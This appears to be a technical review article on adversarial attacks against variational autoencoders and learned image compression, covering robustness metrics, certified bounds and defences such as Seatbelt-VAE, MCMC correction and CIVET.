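The automatic success rates depend heavily on the target. When the target was one randomly chosen 8 from MNIST, the latent attack moved every digit except 0 into a wrong class every time, but none of the reconstructions counted as an 8. When the target was the average code of all the training 8s, 12 to 100 per cent of the reconstructions counted as an 8, depending on the starting digit. The classifier can also count fewer successes than a person would. For SVHN pictures with 0 as the target, it counted 48 to 71 per cent of the latent attack's reconstructions as successes, while inspection by eye found about 85 successes in 100.

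### From a success rate to a curve

In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) objected that the success rates used by Kos and colleagues require labels and measure whether the reconstruction belongs to the right class, not whether it looks like the target. The weakness of Tabacof's earlier method was that it relied on looking at graphs. Their new measure turns those graphs into a number.

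The attacker runs the same attack many times with different penalties for changing the picture, from zero to large enough to prevent any change. Each run gives a point on a distortion–distortion plot. The horizontal axis shows how much the input changed, from 0 for no change to 1 for the full distance between the original picture and the target, which is the same as swapping the pictures. The vertical axis shows how far the output still is from the target. It is 1 for the reconstruction of the unchanged original and 0 for the reconstruction of the target, which is the closest the model can get. The score is the area under the line through the points, usually multiplied by 100, and a higher score means a more resistant model.

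For the points (0, 1), (0.3, 0.2) and (1, 0), the area under the first segment is $0.3 \times (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.18$, and the area under the second is $0.7 \times (0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.07$. The total is 0.25, a score of 25. If the optimiser gets stuck and the output never comes closer than 0.9, so that the points are (0, 1), (0.3, 0.9) and (1, 0.9), the area is $0.285 + 0.63 = 0.915$, a score of about 92. The second set of points could come from a robust model or from a bad attack on the same model as before, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

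Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues calculated it for 72 treatments: three datasets (MNIST, SVHN and CelebA), six model configurations, two sizes of latent code, and attacks on either the code or the output. Each treatment covered 20 pairs of original and target, with 51 penalty weights per pair. Because a VAE samples its code at random, each point on a curve was an average of 128 attacks.

Four of the six configurations were versions of DRAW, a VAE that builds its picture over several steps. DRAW can use an attention mechanism, which restricts each step to a small window of the picture. The scores below are averages over the three datasets and both code sizes.

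| Model | Latent attack | Output attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VAE, fully connected | 25 | 27 |
| VAE, convolutional | 27 | 33 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 19 | 27 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 33 | 37 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 75 | 26 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 95 | 47 |

The 16-step DRAW with attention scores 47 under output attacks, although it looks almost invulnerable under latent attacks, with a score of 95. So inputs that bring its output much closer to the target exist, but the latent attack failed to find them. The small margin of error on the 95, one point either way, reflects how consistently the latent attack failed, not how robust the model is.

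The choice of attack also changes which design seems to help. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that DRAW's repeated steps and its attention both add resistance. Without attention, going from 1 step to 16 raises the score from 19 to 75 under latent attacks, but under output attacks the score goes from 27 to 26. Tested only with latent attacks, the 16-step model would seem three times as resistant as the plain VAE, but the two are about equally resistant under output attacks. Attention, however, raised the average score under both attacks.

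The lower of each model's two scores is the better guide to its resistance, but its true resistance may be lower still. Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues have since found stronger attacks on several other autoencoders (*Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, 2025).

### Do output attacks work?

Tabacof and colleagues said that when they tried to attack the output directly, they only blurred the reconstruction. Kos and colleagues replied that this sounded like their own attack on the VAE loss, which they called very successful. But their SVHN results, with about 5 passable zeros in 100, are closer to what Tabacof and colleagues described.

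Their case for the output attack is better on MNIST, though one piece of evidence is odd. The success rates for latent and output attacks that share a target are given in two tables, which agree to the second decimal place for all 90 pairs of digits. The attacks made changes of different average size, so this may be one table printed twice. However, their other MNIST tables show high success rates for both attacks.

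The 2018 paper, which shares two authors with the 2016 one, gives strong evidence that output attacks can work. Against the fully connected VAE, the output attack was weaker than the latent attack on MNIST (a score of 35 against 27, where lower is stronger), equally strong on SVHN (19 each) and slightly stronger on CelebA (27 against 31). Against the 16-step DRAW, it was far stronger on every dataset. It's not clear why the 2016 output attack failed, because that paper gives no details of it. The loss may be the reason. If the attacker measures distance pixel by pixel and can't reach the target, a blurred mixture of the original and target pictures may have a lower loss than a sharp picture of the wrong thing.

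Researchers still use both approaches. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a latent loss and a pixel loss for untargeted attacks on autoencoders. Given the DRAW results, anyone testing a VAE's robustness should try at least these two attacks.

### Are VAEs harder to attack than classifiers?

Tabacof and colleagues found autoencoders much harder to attack than classifiers. They took 25 random pairs of original and target images from each of MNIST and SVHN and ran the latent attack on each pair with 100 different penalties on distortion. Changes about as small as those that fool a classifier left the reconstruction essentially unchanged. Bringing the reconstruction very close to the target required heavy distortion of the input, although with careful tuning they sometimes found a compromise in which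 the input still resembled the original and the output approached the target. VAEs were slightly more resistant than ordinary autoencoders, whose codes are not random.

They had hoped to find a point at which a little more distortion would suddenly flip the output. Instead, the output approached the target roughly in proportion to the change in the input, then levelled off once the codes matched. Classifiers did show a sudden flip, but only in their probabilities. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the logits into probabilities. The logits also moved in proportion to the change in the input. With two classes, if the target's logit rises steadily from 4 below the other's to 4 above it, the target's probability rises from 2 to 98 per cent, and more than 40 points of that rise come while the two logits are within 1 of each other.

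Part of the difference lies in what counts as success. A classifier's label changes as soon as one logit passes another, so an attacker who gets halfway may already have the wrong label, whereas getting halfway with a VAE gives a picture that is only halfway to the target. This also helps to explain why Kos and colleagues were more optimistic about the attack. They measured success with a classifier at the end of the process, so their test had a threshold too. That is the right test for some purposes. For example, someone who wants an image-compression system to change one figure in a contract doesn't need to reproduce every pixel of a chosen picture.

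But the different definitions don't explain everything. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues also looked at the pictures, and found none in which an attack reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input. The plain VAE's score of 25 fits this. If its curve fell in a straight line to zero and stayed there, it would reach zero at 0.5, so the attacker would have to change the input by half the distance to the target picture.

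Larger models may be easier to attack. Kuzina and colleagues made targeted attacks on NVAE, a VAE with many layers of latent codes, using 15 faces from CelebA and three targets for each. On an index of visual similarity from 0 to 1, the altered inputs scored between 0.97 and 0.99 against the originals, so the changes were slight. Their reconstructions scored only 0.25 to 0.46 against the reconstructions of the originals, and 0.42 to 0.65 against those of the targets. They took on the target's hairstyle, smile and face direction but were not copies of it. When the attack tried to match one, two or four layers of codes, the result was closer to the target than to the original. With eight layers, it was slightly closer to the original.

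The linear example suggests that more pixels help an attacker by providing more small shifts to add up, but picture size alone didn't predict resistance in the 2018 experiments by Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues. They described CelebA, which has the largest pictures, as the hardest dataset to attack, even though MNIST, which has the smallest, had a higher average resistance score across all attacks (47 against 40). SVHN was the easiest to attack, with a score of 31. They had expected SVHN to be harder to attack than MNIST, and left open what makes a model or dataset resistant.

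## Can a VAE be made robust, and how would one know?

Training can make a VAE much harder to attack, but it usually makes the reconstructions somewhat blurrier. Measuring the improvement is more difficult. An attack published in 2025 did up to twice as much damage as earlier ones to a VAE with a well-known defence, and existing proofs of robustness cover only small networks and small images.

### Why small changes grow

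*Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (Willetts, Camuto and colleagues, 2019) traces the weakness to two steps. The encoder may amplify a small change in the picture, and the decoder may amplify the resulting change in the code. The two effects multiply, because the Jacobian of the whole VAE is the decoder's Jacobian times the encoder's. If each amplifies the change it receives fivefold, an input change of norm 0.1 becomes an output change of norm 2.5.

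A Jacobian describes the network around one input. The Lipschitz constant covers all inputs at once. It is the smallest number $M$ for which

$$\|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|_2 \le M\,\|x_1 - x_2\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If the encoder's constant is $b$ and the decoder's is $a$, no input change can grow by more than a factor of $ab$.

The amount of noise in the code also affects robustness. Willetts and colleagues consider a VAE with almost no noise, whose decoder can act as a lookup table. Neighbouring codes then stand for unrelated pictures, and the gaps between them stand for nothing in particular, so an attacker needs to move the code only slightly to change the output picture. With more noise, the decoder receives a range of codes for each training picture and has to return roughly the same picture for all of them, so nearby codes come to represent similar pictures. A standard VAE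 has some noise, but the success of the attacks suggests that it doesn't have enough.

### A margin for one picture

For a classifier, a robustness margin is the distance within which the label stays the same. A VAE's output changes a little with any change in the input, and it also varies from one random draw to the next. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, therefore allow the output some room. They call a VAE $r$-robust to a perturbation if the reconstruction is more likely than not to land within distance $r$ of the one that the clean picture's mean code gives. The margin $R$ is the size below which every perturbation passes this test, and to a first approximation

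$$R \;\ge\; \frac{\min_i \sigma_i(x)\;\Phi^{-1}(p_r)}{\|J(x)\|_F}.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the encoder's standard deviation for coordinate $i$, and $p_r$ is the probability that the reconstruction lands within $r$ without an attack. $J$ is the Jacobian of the encoder's mean, and $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula resembles the certificate that Cohen and colleagues gave for classifiers, and the proof uses the same argument. Their method adds noise to the input, whereas a VAE already has noise in its latent code.

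The linear encoder in the earlier example maps 784 pixels to 20 coordinates. Each coordinate's weights have norm 2.8, so $\|J\|_F = 2.8\sqrt{20} \approx 12.5$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_r = 0.9$, the guaranteed margin is about 0.05. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each pixel by less than half a brightness level out of 255. The bound is pessimistic here because this encoder stretches no direction by more than 2.8, and replacing $\|J\|_F$ with 2.8 would give a margin of 0.23. On trained networks, Camuto and colleagues found the bound fairly close to the margins they measured by attack.

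The result assumes that the encoder is Gaussian with independent noise in each coordinate, and that the attack shifts the mean code but not the standard deviations. Camuto and colleagues checked the second assumption with a maximum damage attack, an untargeted output attack that pushes the reconstruction as far as possible from the clean one, and found that most of the damage came through the mean. The result also assumes that the encoder is linear around the picture. This is exactly true of a network of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) until the perturbation switches a unit on or off, after which the margin is an estimate.

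More noise raises $\sigma$ but lowers $p_r$, because the reconstructions scatter more widely. Once $p_r$ falls below one half, $\Phi^{-1}(p_r)$ is negative and the VAE fails the test even without an attack. Up to a point, though, adding noise increases the margin. When Camuto and colleagues added a constant of 0.1, 0.5 or 1 to the standard deviations of VAEs trained on MNIST, the measured margin grew each time. Penalising the Jacobian directly worked less well, because it made the models worse at generating.

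A VAE can also have a large margin and be useless. One that returns the same grey blur for every picture has a Jacobian of zero and an unlimited margin, because the definition compares the attacked output with the model's own clean output rather than with the original picture. Any report of a margin should therefore include the reconstruction error.

### A certificate chosen before training

Camuto's margin has to wait until the VAE is trained, and it is only approximate. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, fix the Lipschitz constants and the encoder's noise in advance and get a guarantee for every possible input. Suppose two codes come from the encoder, one for the clean picture and one for the attacked picture. Their means differ by at most $b\|\delta\|_2$, and the noise adds some further distance, so the expected squared distance between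 the codes is at most

$$b^2\|\delta\|_2^2 + 4\|\sigma\|_2^2.$$

The reconstructions can differ by more than $r$ only if the codes differ by more than $r/a$. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with probability no greater than its mean divided by the threshold. If the reconstructions must stay within $r$ with probability at least $\rho$, solving for the size of the perturbation gives

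$$R \;\ge\; \frac{1}{b}\sqrt{(1-\rho)\Big(\frac{r}{a}\Big)^2 - 4\|\sigma\|_2^2}.$$

Barrett and colleagues derive a second bound from the tail of the chi-squared distribution and use whichever is larger.

To keep the constants at their chosen values, they made every layer's weight matrix orthonormal, so that it stretches nothing, and multiplied each layer's output by a fixed factor. They tested three-layer networks with ten-coordinate codes on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures of the same size. The margin they estimated by attack was always larger than the certified one, as it should be. The useful constants were between about 5 and 10. Reconstructions were much worse below that range, and above it the models were no more robust than ordinary VAEs.

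Their settings included $r = 8$ and $\rho = 0.5$. With $a = b = 5$ and $\|\sigma\|_2 = 0.1$, the formula certifies perturbations up to 0.22, or about two brightness levels per pixel. With $a = b = 10$, it certifies only 0.05. An output change of norm 8 is also large, equivalent to flipping 64 pixels from black to white, which is more than enough to close the loops of a 3 and make it an 8. The certificate would hold even if almost half of the random draws exceeded that limit, so an attacker who can submit the picture repeatedly has several chances. Barrett and colleagues accept that their bounds are often loose and argue that this may be unavoidable for a guarantee made before training.

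### Changing what the VAE learns

The simplest defence is to multiply the KL term in the training objective by a number $\beta$ greater than 1, which gives a $\beta$-VAE. Camuto and colleagues showed that the best possible encoder distribution is then

$$q(z|x) \;\propto\; p(z)\,p(x|z)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 10$, the picture's log-likelihood gets a tenth of its usual weight, so the distribution over codes stays wide and close to the prior. In the paper's experiments, a larger $\beta$ increased the encoder's noise and shrank its Jacobian, and the margins on MNIST grew. The drawback is a loss of detail, since many pictures share the same region of code space.

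Willetts and colleagues penalised only one part of the KL term, the total correlation, which measures how strongly the coordinates of the code depend on one another across the whole dataset. This model, the $\beta$-TCVAE, loses less detail for the same increase in noise. They then added more layers of codes. A plain chain of layers didn't help, probably because its decoder reads only the lowest layer, so an attacker needs to control only that layer. Robustness improved when they let the decoder read every layer, in a model they named the Seatbelt-VAE.

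One demonstration on CelebA used a latent attack to try to turn a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman into one of the editor Anna Wintour. The ordinary VAE's output looked a good deal like Wintour, while the Seatbelt-VAE's still looked like Jackman. The $\beta$-TCVAE's output looked like neither, so the attack on it failed to reach its target but would have satisfied an attacker who only wanted to spoil the picture.

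The size of the improvement depends on how it is measured. For the most heavily penalised Seatbelt-VAEs, the latent loss left at the end of an attack rose about ten-million-fold on pictures of chairs and faces, while the negative log-likelihood of the target picture only doubled. The negative log-likelihood is closer to what a viewer would see. Classifiers that read the latent code give a more concrete test. On the SVHN house numbers, an attack cut the classifier's accuracy from 72 to 15 per cent with an ordinary VAE, and from 78 to 57 per cent with a Seatbelt-VAE. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, accuracy fell from 57 to 16 per cent with the ordinary VAE and from 48 to 39 per cent with the Seatbelt-VAE.

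Other researchers have not always reproduced the benefit of the penalties. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC*, Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak (2022) ran untargeted latent attacks on models with a single layer of codes. They measured how similar the reconstructions were before and after the attack, using the same visual similarity index as for NVAE. At an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 on MNIST, the ordinary VAE scored 0.36, the $\beta$-VAE 0.50 and the $\beta$-TCVAE 0.46. On Fashion-MNIST the order reversed, and the ordinary VAE scored 0.47, the $\beta$-VAE 0.41 and the $\beta$-TCVAE 0.42. Willetts and colleagues used different datasets and a different kind of attack, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to recommend either penalty as a general defence.

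Cemgil and others took an approach closer to adversarial training. *Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data* (2024) describes their smooth encoder as training on attacked copies of the data and pulling the code of each copy towards the code of its original. This requires running an attack at every training step and guessing which attacks to expect. A VAE also often fails to encode its own output back to the code that produced it, so their second method, the autoencoding VAE, alternates the encoder and decoder during training to make the two agree.

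Kuzina and colleagues quote the results on coloured MNIST digits, where the score is the share of digits that a classifier still gets right from the attacked code. A smooth encoder trained for a budget of 0.1 kept 89 per cent at that budget but only 2 per cent at 0.2, while one trained for 0.2 kept 87 per cent at 0.2. The autoencoding VAE kept 88 per cent at 0.1 and 55 per cent at 0.2. An ordinary VAE kept 4 per cent or less at either budget. If the figures are right, these defences are strong but can lose almost all their protection at twice the budget they were trained for. But Kuzina and colleagues suspected an error in the original papers, because the reported reconstruction errors were about five times those of their own models.

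### Correcting the code afterwards

Kuzina and colleagues proposed a defence that does not change the trained VAE. The encoder quickly estimates which codes could have produced an image. The decoder and the prior define the exact distribution over those codes, the posterior $p(z|x) \propto p(x|z)\,p(z)$. A perturbation can make the encoder's estimate very inaccurate, but if the image still looks almost the same, the codes that explained the original should still explain it fairly well. The defence starts from the encoder's estimate and moves towards codes that are more probable under the posterior.

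It does so by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the code as a ball on a surface whose height is

$$U(z) = -\log p(x_a|z) - \log p(z),$$

where $x_a$ is the attacked picture. Each step gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a while using the gradient of $U$, and accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that makes the positions follow the posterior in the long run. Kuzina and colleagues proved a bound on how far the corrected code's distribution can lie from the encoder's distribution for the clean picture. It is a sum of three terms. One shrinks as the number of steps grows, one reflects how badly the encoder approximates the posterior even without an attack, and one comes from the attack itself. The proof that the last term is small holds only as the perturbation shrinks towards zero, so it gives no certificate at any particular budget.

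The experiments were encouraging for reconstruction. At a budget of 0.2, the similarity score rose from 0.36 to 0.76 on MNIST and from 0.19 to 0.90 on coloured MNIST, though only from 0.47 to 0.54 on Fashion-MNIST. Reconstruction of clean pictures also improved. The results were less encouraging for classification from the corrected code. On MNIST, accuracy under attack rose from 5 to 19 per cent, but accuracy without an attack fell from 90 to 76 per cent. For the digits in coloured MNIST, accuracy without an attack fell from 100 to 42 per cent. The defence is also slow, because Kuzina and colleagues tried up to 1,000 steps per picture and each step runs the decoder several times.

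Most of these tests assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. In one experiment the attacker did know and optimised through the Monte Carlo steps, and damaging the reconstruction was much harder. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the defence is random and makes the computation much longer, and Athalye and colleagues identified both properties as causes of gradient masking.

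### Training against a proven limit

*Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes CIVET, which trains a VAE to lower a proven upper limit on its error. CIVET builds on interval bound propagation. If each input to a layer has a known lower and upper bound, simple arithmetic gives bounds for each output. Repeating this layer by layer turns a box around the network's input into a box that contains every output those inputs can produce.

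A VAE complicates this because it draws its code at random from a Gaussian, which has no outer limit. CIVET first passes the box of allowed inputs through the encoder, which gives an interval for each mean and each standard deviation. It then looks for a box in code space, which Xu and colleagues call a support set, that contains the random code with, for example, 95 per cent probability, whichever allowed input the attacker picks. The worst case is always a Gaussian with its mean at one end of the interval and the largest standard deviation. If a mean can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation anywhere from 1 to 2, the support set for one coordinate runs from −3.54 to 4.54. With 32 coordinates, each interval must contain its coordinate with probability $0.95^{1/32}$, about 99.8 per cent, for the whole box to contain the code with 95 per cent probability. Finally, interval bounds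 carry the box through the decoder and give the largest error any code inside it can cause.

Every step is differentiable, so training can reduce this limit directly. A 95 per cent box is wide and its limit is loose, so Xu and colleagues used three boxes, for 65, 80 and 95 per cent, and gave most of the weight to the smallest box. Unlike Barrett's method, CIVET doesn't require a fixed amount of encoder noise or a special type of layer.

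The table gives mean squared error per pixel. The attacked figure is the larger of two averages, one for a latent attack and one for a maximum damage attack.

| Data and $\ell_\infty$ budget | Training | No attack | Attacked | Certified limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Standard | 0.0023 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |
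| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 0.0041 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 0.0043 | 0.0173 | 0.0760 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns, apart from the 5 per cent of draws that the certificate leaves out. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the upper figure is more than four times the lower, so the model may be nearly as good as CIVET's or far worse. CIVET's range is narrow. On MNIST, its certified limit is only 14 per cent above the error that the attacks achieved, so no future attack within the budget can raise that error much. The errors are measured against the original picture, so a VAE that always returns a grey blur would score badly.

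CIVET's certified limit on CIFAR-10 was roughly half that of Barrett's Lipschitz-constrained VAEs. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, CIVET's limit was slightly higher, and so worse, at 0.0507 against 0.0486. However, Barrett's guarantee covers every input in advance, while CIVET's has to be computed for each image.

Xu and colleagues also trained a VAE that predicts the state of a radio channel between a mobile base station and a phone. At the largest attack budget they tried, the ordinary model's certified signal-to-noise ratio was −2.35 decibels, so the error could be stronger than the signal. Training with CIVET raised the certified ratio to 13.88 decibels, but lowered the ratio without an attack by about 2 decibels from the ordinary model's 17.79. On CIFAR-10, training with CIVET took 296 minutes, compared with 45 for an ordinary VAE and 73 for a Lipschitz-constrained one.

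### Were the earlier attacks strong enough?

When a model has no robustness certificate, the evidence for its robustness depends on the strength of the attacks used to test it. Ramanaik and colleagues argue that attacks on autoencoders often stall because the gradient vanishes, which can happen even when the model is not robust. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by each layer's weight matrix. A matrix with singular values near zero almost erases the gradient in some directions, and a few such layers in a row can erase most of it. The optimiser then has almost no gradient to follow near the starting picture, although a damaging perturbation may lie a little further off and still within the budget.

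Their attack, GRILL, keeps a usable gradient by measuring the disturbance at every layer. If $\phi_k(x)$ is the output of the first $k$ of $n$ layers, $\mathcal{Y}(x)$ is the reconstruction and $\Delta$ is a distance, the attacker maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x_a) = \Delta\big(\mathcal{Y}(x_a), \mathcal{Y}(x)\big)\,\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \Delta\big(\phi_k(x_a), \phi_k(x)\big)$$

within the budget. Writing $\delta^*$ for the distance at the output and $\delta_k$ for the distance after layer $k$, the gradient is

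$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \Big(\sum_k \delta_k\Big)\nabla\delta^* + \delta^*\sum_k \nabla\delta_k.$$

If the output gradient $\nabla\delta^*$ vanishes, the early layers still give the attack a direction, and the factor $\delta^*$ gives that direction more weight when the output is also changing. When Ramanaik and colleagues dropped that factor and summed the layers' contributions, the attack became weaker.

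They tested five autoencoders, three of them VAEs: a $\beta$-VAE, a TC-VAE (trained with the total-correlation penalty) and the many-layered NVAE. The other two are DiffAE, which decodes with a diffusion model that builds a picture by removing noise in steps, and the masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of photographs. For each model and budget, they looked for one perturbation that would damage every picture, and they measured the $\ell_2$ change in the output over 2,000 pictures. They then repeated the test with the Monte Carlo defence in place, using an adaptive attack. The table gives the increase in distortion over the strongest earlier attack.

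| Autoencoder | Trained on | No defence | Monte Carlo defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NVAE | CelebA faces | 38 to 57% | up to 102% |
| $\beta$-VAE | CelebA faces | About none | up to 78% |
| TC-VAE | CelebA faces | up to 13% | up to 35% |
| DiffAE | FFHQ faces | 14 to 16% | up to 15% |
| Masked autoencoder | ImageNet photographs | About none | None |

The results without a defence mostly fit the explanation. NVAE has near-zero singular values throughout and DiffAE has them in the last layer of its encoder, while the other three have few. The TC-VAE is an exception, and Ramanaik and colleagues concede that GRILL must help there in some other way. Their use of the Adam optimiser also casts some doubt on the explanation. Adam rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradient, so a small gradient should not slow it much. The loss of particular directions seems a more likely cause than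 small gradients alone.

The "strongest earlier attack" also means something different from row to row. For NVAE and DiffAE, the comparison includes only latent attacks, because running their decoders takes a lot of compute. An output attack might do far better on NVAE, as with the 16-step DRAW model, and part of the 102 per cent could then be due to a weak baseline.

Even so, the results undermine the earlier test of the Monte Carlo defence. On the $\beta$-VAE, GRILL had no advantage without the defence, but with it GRILL caused up to 78 per cent more distortion than the best older attack. This suggests that the defence had been hindering the attacker's search as well as repairing the code. It still repairs the code to some extent, since the adaptive attacks caused less distortion overall with the defence than without it. The masked autoencoder showed no gain because the defence does little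 for a model whose code isn't random.

Barrett's comparison of Lipschitz-constrained and ordinary VAEs is probably more reliable. The constrained VAEs use orthonormal layers, which have no singular values near zero, so any distortion from weak gradients would have made the ordinary VAEs look more robust than they are.

### Open questions for VAEs

Nobody has shown that these certificates work at realistic image sizes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and a 256 by 256 colour image has 64 times as many, so an $\ell_2$ certificate of the same radius covers only an eighth of the change per pixel when the change is spread evenly. Interval bounds treat each coordinate separately, so their boxes include combinations of values that no input could produce, and this excess grows with every layer. Xu and colleagues suggest replacing the boxes with shapes that can capture dependencies between coordinates,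 which would give tighter bounds but take more computation.

Discrete codes are mostly outside this work. A vector-quantised VAE replaces each part of the code with the nearest entry in a fixed list, so a small change has no effect unless it moves some part to a different entry, and then the output jumps. The margin, the Lipschitz certificate and CIVET in its present form all assume Gaussian noise in the code, and Ramanaik and colleagues say that GRILL does not extend directly to discrete codes. An attacker could try the usual workaround for steps without a useful derivative. A defender could try to certify that no entry changes, as one certifies a classifier's label, which may be easier than bounding a continuous code.

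The hardest problem may be how to measure harm. CIVET's limit on MNIST, a squared error of 0.0089 per pixel, adds up to about 7 over the whole image, the same as turning seven black pixels white. Nobody would notice that error if it were spread over the whole picture, but concentrated in one place it might join two strokes and change the digit. The similarity index that Kuzina and colleagues used follows human vision more closely than squared error, but it has no certificate and doesn't account for whether the changed part mattered. For a scanned contract, a useful certificate would guarantee that no character changes, which neither a pixel distance nor a similarity index can express.

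## Do attacks on VAEs matter for systems in use?

Attacks on VAEs matter most where the model's weights are public and other software depends on the codes it produces. In image compression, an attack can ruin the decoded picture or inflate the file, although researchers have demonstrated this on freely available codecs rather than on running services. Artists and people who appear in photographs use the same kind of attack to protect their pictures, by altering them to disrupt the encoders in image generators such as Stable Diffusion. This protection often fails because the person copying a picture can remove the alterations or switch to another encoder.

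### Corrupting a compressed picture

A learned codec has an encoder and a decoder, like a VAE, but it rounds each coordinate of the latent code to a whole number. For storage, the codec packs the rounded numbers into bits, with short bit strings for values that a further network, the entropy model, considers likely. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(\hat{y})\big] + \lambda\, d(x, \hat{x}),$$

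where $\hat{y}$ is the rounded code, $p$ is the probability the entropy model gives it, and $d$ is the distortion. The left-hand term is the expected file size in bits. It does the job of the KL term in a VAE, and $\lambda$ sets how much distortion matters compared with size.

White-box attacks are realistic here because the networks in a compression standard have to be public so that everyone can use them. One such standard, JPEG AI, already exists. *NIC-RobustBench* (Bychkov, Abud and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first for neural image compression.

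Researchers usually report the damage as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is $-10\log_{10}$ of the mean squared error when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The typical error is about half a brightness level out of 255 at a PSNR of 55 decibels, 14 levels at 25 decibels, and about 90 levels at 9 decibels.

Kalmykov, Dibo and colleagues (2025) attacked three codecs in *T-MLA*. On one, ordinary PGD changed the input by about 2.5 levels per pixel and reduced the decoded picture to 8.9 decibels. Their attack does less damage but is harder to see. It hides the change in faint texture, altering each picture by only 0.4 to 0.9 levels on average, and aims for a decoded picture of 25 decibels. The decoded pictures still scored about 0.97 on an index of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, so most of the content survived. The published algorithm doesn't round the altered picture to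 whole brightness levels. Saving the picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would round it, which might erase much of such a small change.

*Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression* (2024) reports that attacks on picture quality concentrate abnormal values in small areas. An average across the whole picture can hide this damage even when it is serious, which could matter a great deal if a damaged area contains a face or a number plate.

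### Decoding to a different picture

Kos and colleagues imagined an attack that makes a receiver decode something other than what the sender saw. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) achieved this in *Control Your View* on photographs of 768 by 512 pixels. Earlier work had achieved it only on images of digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels.

PGD with a fixed step size fails at this task because a good codec returns nearly what it receives, so for most pictures a small change to the input produces an equally small change in the output. The gradient then just points from the original picture to the target, and every pixel moves in that direction until it reaches the limit of the budget. To succeed, the attacker has to find one of the narrow regions where the codec amplifies changes. Reaching such a region takes large steps, but large steps also move the picture back out of it. Liang and colleagues therefore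 started with large steps and halved the step size after each fifth of the run.

The attack still takes a lot of computation and is easy to notice. With a budget of 0.10 (about 25 brightness levels), the decoded pictures came within 18 to 23 decibels of the target, depending on the codec, after 1,500 to 40,000 steps. Liang and colleagues say that attacking a single picture can take nearly as much computation as training a small model. At a budget of 0.08, one codec's files grew from 0.11 to 0.99 bits per pixel and another's from 0.11 to 2.6, while a third codec failed to finish encoding within five minutes.

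### Inflating the file

An attacker may want the large file in order to fill a device's storage or use up its bandwidth. Suppose the entropy model predicts that a coordinate will be near 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Storing a 0 then takes about 0.55 bits, while storing a 3 takes about 22, some 40 times as many. The attacker looks for a small change to the picture that gives many coordinates unlikely values like this.

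In *MALICE*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this with repeated gradient-sign steps on 24 photographs, limiting the change to 7 brightness levels averaged over the pixels. The table gives the range over six quality settings for four of their codecs.

| How the entropy model predicts the code | Growth in file size |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed probabilities | 1.6 to 2.5 times |
| Predicted spread for each coordinate | 4.0 to 6.6 times |
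| Predicted mean and spread | 3.5 to 32.7 times |
| Mean and spread, also using coordinates already decoded | 17.1 to 56.3 times |

More precise predictions make ordinary files smaller, but probably also make a wrong prediction increase file size more. Factors other than the entropy model also matter. One codec had the most elaborate kind of entropy model, but with attention layers in its encoder and decoder, and its files grew by a factor of only 2.8 to 8.6.

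An attack on learned image compression can enlarge the compressed file while the decoded picture still looks normal. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Image Compression Against Rate-Distortion Attacks* (2024) defines the attacker's loss as $-\gamma_r \mathcal{R} - \gamma_d \mathcal{D}$, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the file size and $\mathcal{D}$ the distortion. With a positive $\gamma_r$ and a negative $\gamma_d$, minimising this loss increases the file size and keeps the distortion low.

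Newer codecs are no safer. Liang, Pun and Lin (2026), in *Fast Test-Time Refinement for Robust Learned Image Compression*, attacked five codecs with 400 steps of PGD and a budget of 16 levels. The resulting files averaged an estimated 18 bits per pixel, three quarters of the 24 bits an uncompressed colour picture uses.

### Who can attack a codec, and how to stop them

Attackers who lack the model's weights do much worse. Liu and colleagues built a substitute network modelled on the older JPEG format, and pictures designed to attack it enlarged the real codecs' files by a factor of at most 1.9. Bychkov and colleagues tried two standard query attacks on picture quality, with 10,000 queries per picture, and both did negligible damage. However, adversarial pictures made for one codec transferred well to the same codec at other compression settings, and sometimes to different codecs.

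Across the ten types of codec in the benchmark, larger models were easier to attack, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between model size and attack success. The three codecs built on generative models (a VAE with several layers of codes, a GAN and a diffusion model) were among the least robust. Settings that compress more strongly were more robust, perhaps because they discard the fine detail that contains the perturbations.

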